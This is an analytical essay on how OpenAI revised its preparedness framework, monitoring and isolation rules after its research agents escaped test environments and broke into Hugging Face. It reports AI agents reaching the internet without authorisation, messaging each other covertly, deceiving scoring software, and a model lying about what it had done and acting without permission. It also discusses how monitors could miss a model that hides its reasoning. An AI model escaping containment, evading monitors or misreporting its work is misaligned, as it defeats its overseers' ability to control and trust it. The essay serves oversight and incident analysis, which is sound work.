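On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and involve outside organisations. The Next Web described this as a rewrite already under way. But *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI was still using the old levels in November, when it rated another model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December.

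So far, then, OpenAI has changed its practice. This probably matters more for safety in the short run, and engineers can't wait for a policy document before fixing a security hole. But a company can abandon a practice more quietly than a published rule. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, so it's unclear who will write the new version of the framework.

The vagueness of the 2025 text gives OpenAI less reason to hurry to revise it after an incident. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on that version, calls the standard for High "super vague". Under such a standard, OpenAI can demand much more of its engineers, or less, without changing the text.

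A more substantial change may come from safety cases, which are arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to safety-critical industries. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before a frontier training run. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run should also hold them accountable for the safety case and any incident.

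A safety case could have made the warnings of May and June harder to ignore. To argue that the July tests were safe, someone would have had to write down that the agents couldn't communicate or reach the internet, and that staff would notice if they did. An engineer who saw agents do both in May would then have known that the argument had failed and that the tests needed a new one.

However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Read literally, they wouldn't have applied to the July tests, which weren't training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Until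 it publishes one, outsiders can't check whether a particular run had a safety case or whether anyone vetoed it.

OpenAI has since suggested that all developers should share some of these rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would set these levels partly by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text. This is a general measure, whereas the framework sets separate levels for dangers such as cyberattacks. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's mistake in July was to underestimate a model, and a threshold that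 leaves out some of a model's abilities could lead to the same mistake.

### How much of the change the incident caused

OpenAI names a second cause for all of this besides the break-in. In early August, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it stated that Astra had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the model's development for this reason, so it would have had to do so even if the agents had never escaped.

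OpenAI's statements make it possible to separate some of the changes by cause:

| Change | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research models that could run code or use tools with internet access | Break-in | OpenAI did this immediately afterwards |
| Monitoring training and tests at Sol's level or above | Mainly the break-in | OpenAI's technical report presents this as a lesson from the incident |
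| Monitoring all work in which Astra uses tools | Astra | The rule dates from 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | Both | OpenAI cites both |
| Ending live internet access in frontier training | Break-in, probably along with the September incident | OpenAI cites the break-in, but announced the rule after both |
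| Not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Neither | The model did badly in its own tests |

The best evidence that the break-in made a difference is that monitoring now covers models weaker than Astra. Astra's Critical rating is a reason to watch Astra closely, but not to spend a lot of computing power watching models at Sol's level. But a model at that level helped break into Hugging Face, and the model mainly responsible was of a similar size.

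Even so, OpenAI was already moving in this direction. On 20 July, the day before it announced that its agents were behind the break-in, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how a different model failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before it restored some access. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI also acknowledges that many of its methods for improving models' behaviour were in development well before July. The break-in probably led OpenAI to use these methods sooner and more widely.

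In October OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and put faithfulness to human intent at its centre. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions the Hugging Face incident as background. The new emphasis would make sense as a response to the incident, but the report doesn't show that the incident caused the revision, and timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

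### Testing a revision on old and new cases

When OpenAI replayed the incident, it found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is its strongest evidence for the new monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, so a day's warning would have been very valuable.

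But the replay tested the new monitoring on the incident that prompted the change. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July, so it would be surprising if they then missed that behaviour. Although failing the replay would have shown that the new monitoring was inadequate, passing it is weak evidence that the monitoring will detect something different.

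The replay also shows only that an alert would have gone out. Staff received an alert on 27 June too, and kept the test running. The new rule about pausing after 30 minutes should help, but it still relies on people not dismissing an alert as false too quickly.

That is more likely if most alerts are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI runs 100,000 harmless tests a week and one dangerous one, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless test in 1,000. Staff would get about 100 false alerts for every real one, and would soon expect the next alert to be false. Replaying the break-in can't reveal this problem, because every alert in it is real.

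A developer can learn more by running several kinds of test:

| Test | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the incident that prompted the change | The new rule would have caught that case | Anything that looks different |
| Replay older incidents that its designers didn't use | The rule isn't tailored to one case | New kinds of failure |
| Run it on ordinary, harmless work | False alarms are rare enough for staff to take alerts seriously | Real failures |
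| Stage new attempts to defeat it | It withstands the attacks that the testers thought of | Attacks that nobody thought of |
| Wait for a real incident | It works in practice | Little, but the harm may already have happened |

Past incidents at other companies are especially useful for testing a monitor because its engineers didn't design it around them. OpenAI could test its monitor on the logs of Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins if those companies shared them. It already stages new attempts, and in its November post it describes having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries and contact agents they shouldn't be able to contact. This is a much harder test than replaying past incidents, but it will reveal only the weaknesses that those models can find and choose to use.

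On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and put a question to a public chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the training of its most capable models.

Detection seems to have worked this time, but isolation clearly failed. One escape refutes the claim that OpenAI's training runs can't reach the internet, but catching it is weaker evidence that the monitor is reliable, because a mediocre monitor could easily catch one escape. If an analyst starts out thinking the monitor is equally likely to catch 90% or 50% of escapes, a single success should raise their confidence in the 90% figure from 50% to about 64%.

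The September incident is also weaker evidence against the new security measures than it first appears. OpenAI was still moving research work onto its stricter systems in late August, so this run may not have had all the new barriers. The harm was also far smaller, since asking a chatbot a question is much less serious than breaking into another company. The most encouraging difference is that OpenAI stopped the run in September, whereas in May the training and tests continued for weeks after staff noticed agents reaching the internet.

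### Revisions after other incidents, and after none

OpenAI had made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. This behaviour, known as sycophancy, can be dangerous when somebody asks a chatbot to confirm a delusion or approve a reckless plan. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

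OpenAI's usual tests of the model had given good results, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour, including deception, block a release even when other results were good.

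OpenAI made these changes to its pre-release review, not to its Preparedness Framework, which it had revised about ten days before the update. Leaving the framework alone was reasonable because it covers severe harms like biological weapons, and adding tests for every unpleasant chatbot habit would make it unwieldy. But both incidents show the same weakness, since someone at or working for OpenAI noticed that something was wrong and no rule required the company to stop.

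OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a late test of the 2025 promise. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. Concerns about behaviour therefore blocked a release. This is only modest evidence that the 2025 revision worked, because by then OpenAI had much stronger reasons to be careful, including the break-in and the September incident.

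Anthropic's response to its own break-ins in August 2026 was similar to OpenAI's, though Anthropic could point to the misconfiguration as an explanation and OpenAI had no equivalent. It halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also added the deliberately misconfigured task described earlier to its pre-release tests. That task recreates the failure, so it should show whether a model will behave the same way again, but it won't reveal much about other kinds of failure.

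It is risky to assume that every precaution is a response to an incident. According to InfoCom, Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that it had made this decision independently of any security incidents. The company has some interest in saying so, but the timing does not prove otherwise.

Companies also revise their frameworks without an incident, sometimes to loosen them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Press reports attributed the change to the wish not to fall behind rather than to an incident.

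Someone who studied only revisions that followed incidents would again be selecting on the outcome. They would miss this revision and might conclude that frameworks keep getting stricter. Anthropic also paused some of its training six months after dropping the pledge, so the written rule was a poor guide to what it did. Judging a developer's caution requires looking at both its framework and its decisions.

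### When the EU's code requires a reassessment

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires each company that signs to have a safety framework and to assess it at least once every 12 months.

An assessment has to come sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The code gives three examples. One is a serious incident or near miss that probably indicates unacceptable risks from at least one of the company's models. The others are major changes in how the company develops models and major changes in the risks themselves, for example because a safeguard has become less effective.

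The incident can involve the company's own model or a similar one. A break-in by OpenAI's agents could oblige Anthropic or Google to review its framework, even if its own models had caused no incident. This is a sensible way for companies to learn from each other's incidents, as long as the other company checks whether it has the same weakness instead of just copying OpenAI's response.

The company must consider both whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The answers can differ, as in July, when OpenAI's practice had gaps that the framework neither required nor forbade. The company must reassess the framework, but it doesn't have to change it if it honestly concludes that the framework is still adequate. If it does update the framework, it must include a changelog that explains how and why.

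The Hugging Face break-in may not have triggered this duty. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and an internal research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the code doesn't apply. The company must also judge whether the incident "probably" indicates an unacceptable risk, which is open to dispute. OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in an "outlier scenario", with impossible tasks, very persistent agents and unexpected messages between them. Unauthorized internet access was less unusual, since OpenAI's agents gained it in May, June, July and September.

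In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to show how it meets legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the AI Act covers, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's own decisions and can go beyond the law. The EU's duty to reassess presumably applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI could update either framework without changing the other, so anyone checking its response to an incident should look at both.

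The reference to near misses may be the most useful part of the rule. By the end of June, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet and communicate when they weren't supposed to. If the company had treated those events as a reason to reassess its rules, it would have had about two weeks to act before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How to check a revision

1. **Name the assumption that failed.** The company should say whether it was in the framework or only in its practice, and whether the rule was wrong or staff didn't follow it. A new rule won't help if staff had ignored an adequate one.
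2. **Give each change its own cause.** If a company presents ten changes as a response to an incident, some may be measures that it had already planned or that the existing framework required. They may still be good measures, but they aren't evidence that the company learned from the incident.
3. **Make the new requirements measurable.** An outsider with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI paused an activity within 30 minutes or halted a model's output within 35 seconds. Nobody could check in the same way whether it had "sufficiently" reduced a risk.
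4. **Decide who can say no.** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, oversees the framework and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them. A manager's veto over a training run is a stronger check, though managers whose careers depend on releasing models may seldom use it.
5. **Let outsiders see the evidence.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's technical report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote some, but it chose the extracts. Readers can judge the remedy much better if investigators with their own access to the logs publish their findings too.
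6. **Count the cost.** OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. This is probably worth paying for agents that can break into other companies. But an expensive safeguard is tempting to switch off when a deadline is near, so the framework should say who may do that and under what conditions.
7. **Ask how the next failure could be different.** A company naturally fixes what went wrong last time, and the fixes can make it overconfident about everything else.

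The last check is the hardest, because OpenAI's new measures fit the July incident so well. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, even when they were trying to deceive the scoring software, so a monitor that reads their reasoning was bound to find a lot. It might find nothing if a future model attacked a system without writing down its plan. In its guidelines, OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its plans. The company also tests how well its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and those tests deserve at least as much attention as the replay.

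The threshold for compulsory monitoring has a related weakness. It applies to training and tests with models at Sol's level or above, so OpenAI has to judge a model's capability before it knows whether to monitor it. In July, OpenAI underestimated the model behind the break-in. The rule would now cover that model, but another underestimated model could still be tested without monitoring. By November, the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, which reduces this danger for models that employees use. Monitoring every test with tools, whatever the model's estimated level, would remove the danger for tests but cost more.

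Cutting off internet access also protects only against agents that shouldn't have it. Customers often want an agent that can browse websites, send emails and change files, and such an agent can do harm without escaping a sealed environment. The Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database already had the access it needed. Once customers are using an agent, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and the controls around it, and testing how well agents stay inside a sealed environment provides very little evidence of how well those safeguards work.

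A developer can look for the next failure by changing one feature of the last one at a time. OpenAI could repeat the July tests in a safe copy of its systems with agents that can't communicate, then with a weaker model, then with one that writes down much less of its reasoning. It could also give an agent legitimate internet access and an impossible task, and see whether it stops. New safeguards that work only when all the conditions of July are present would protect OpenAI only against an incident that is unlikely to happen again in the same form.
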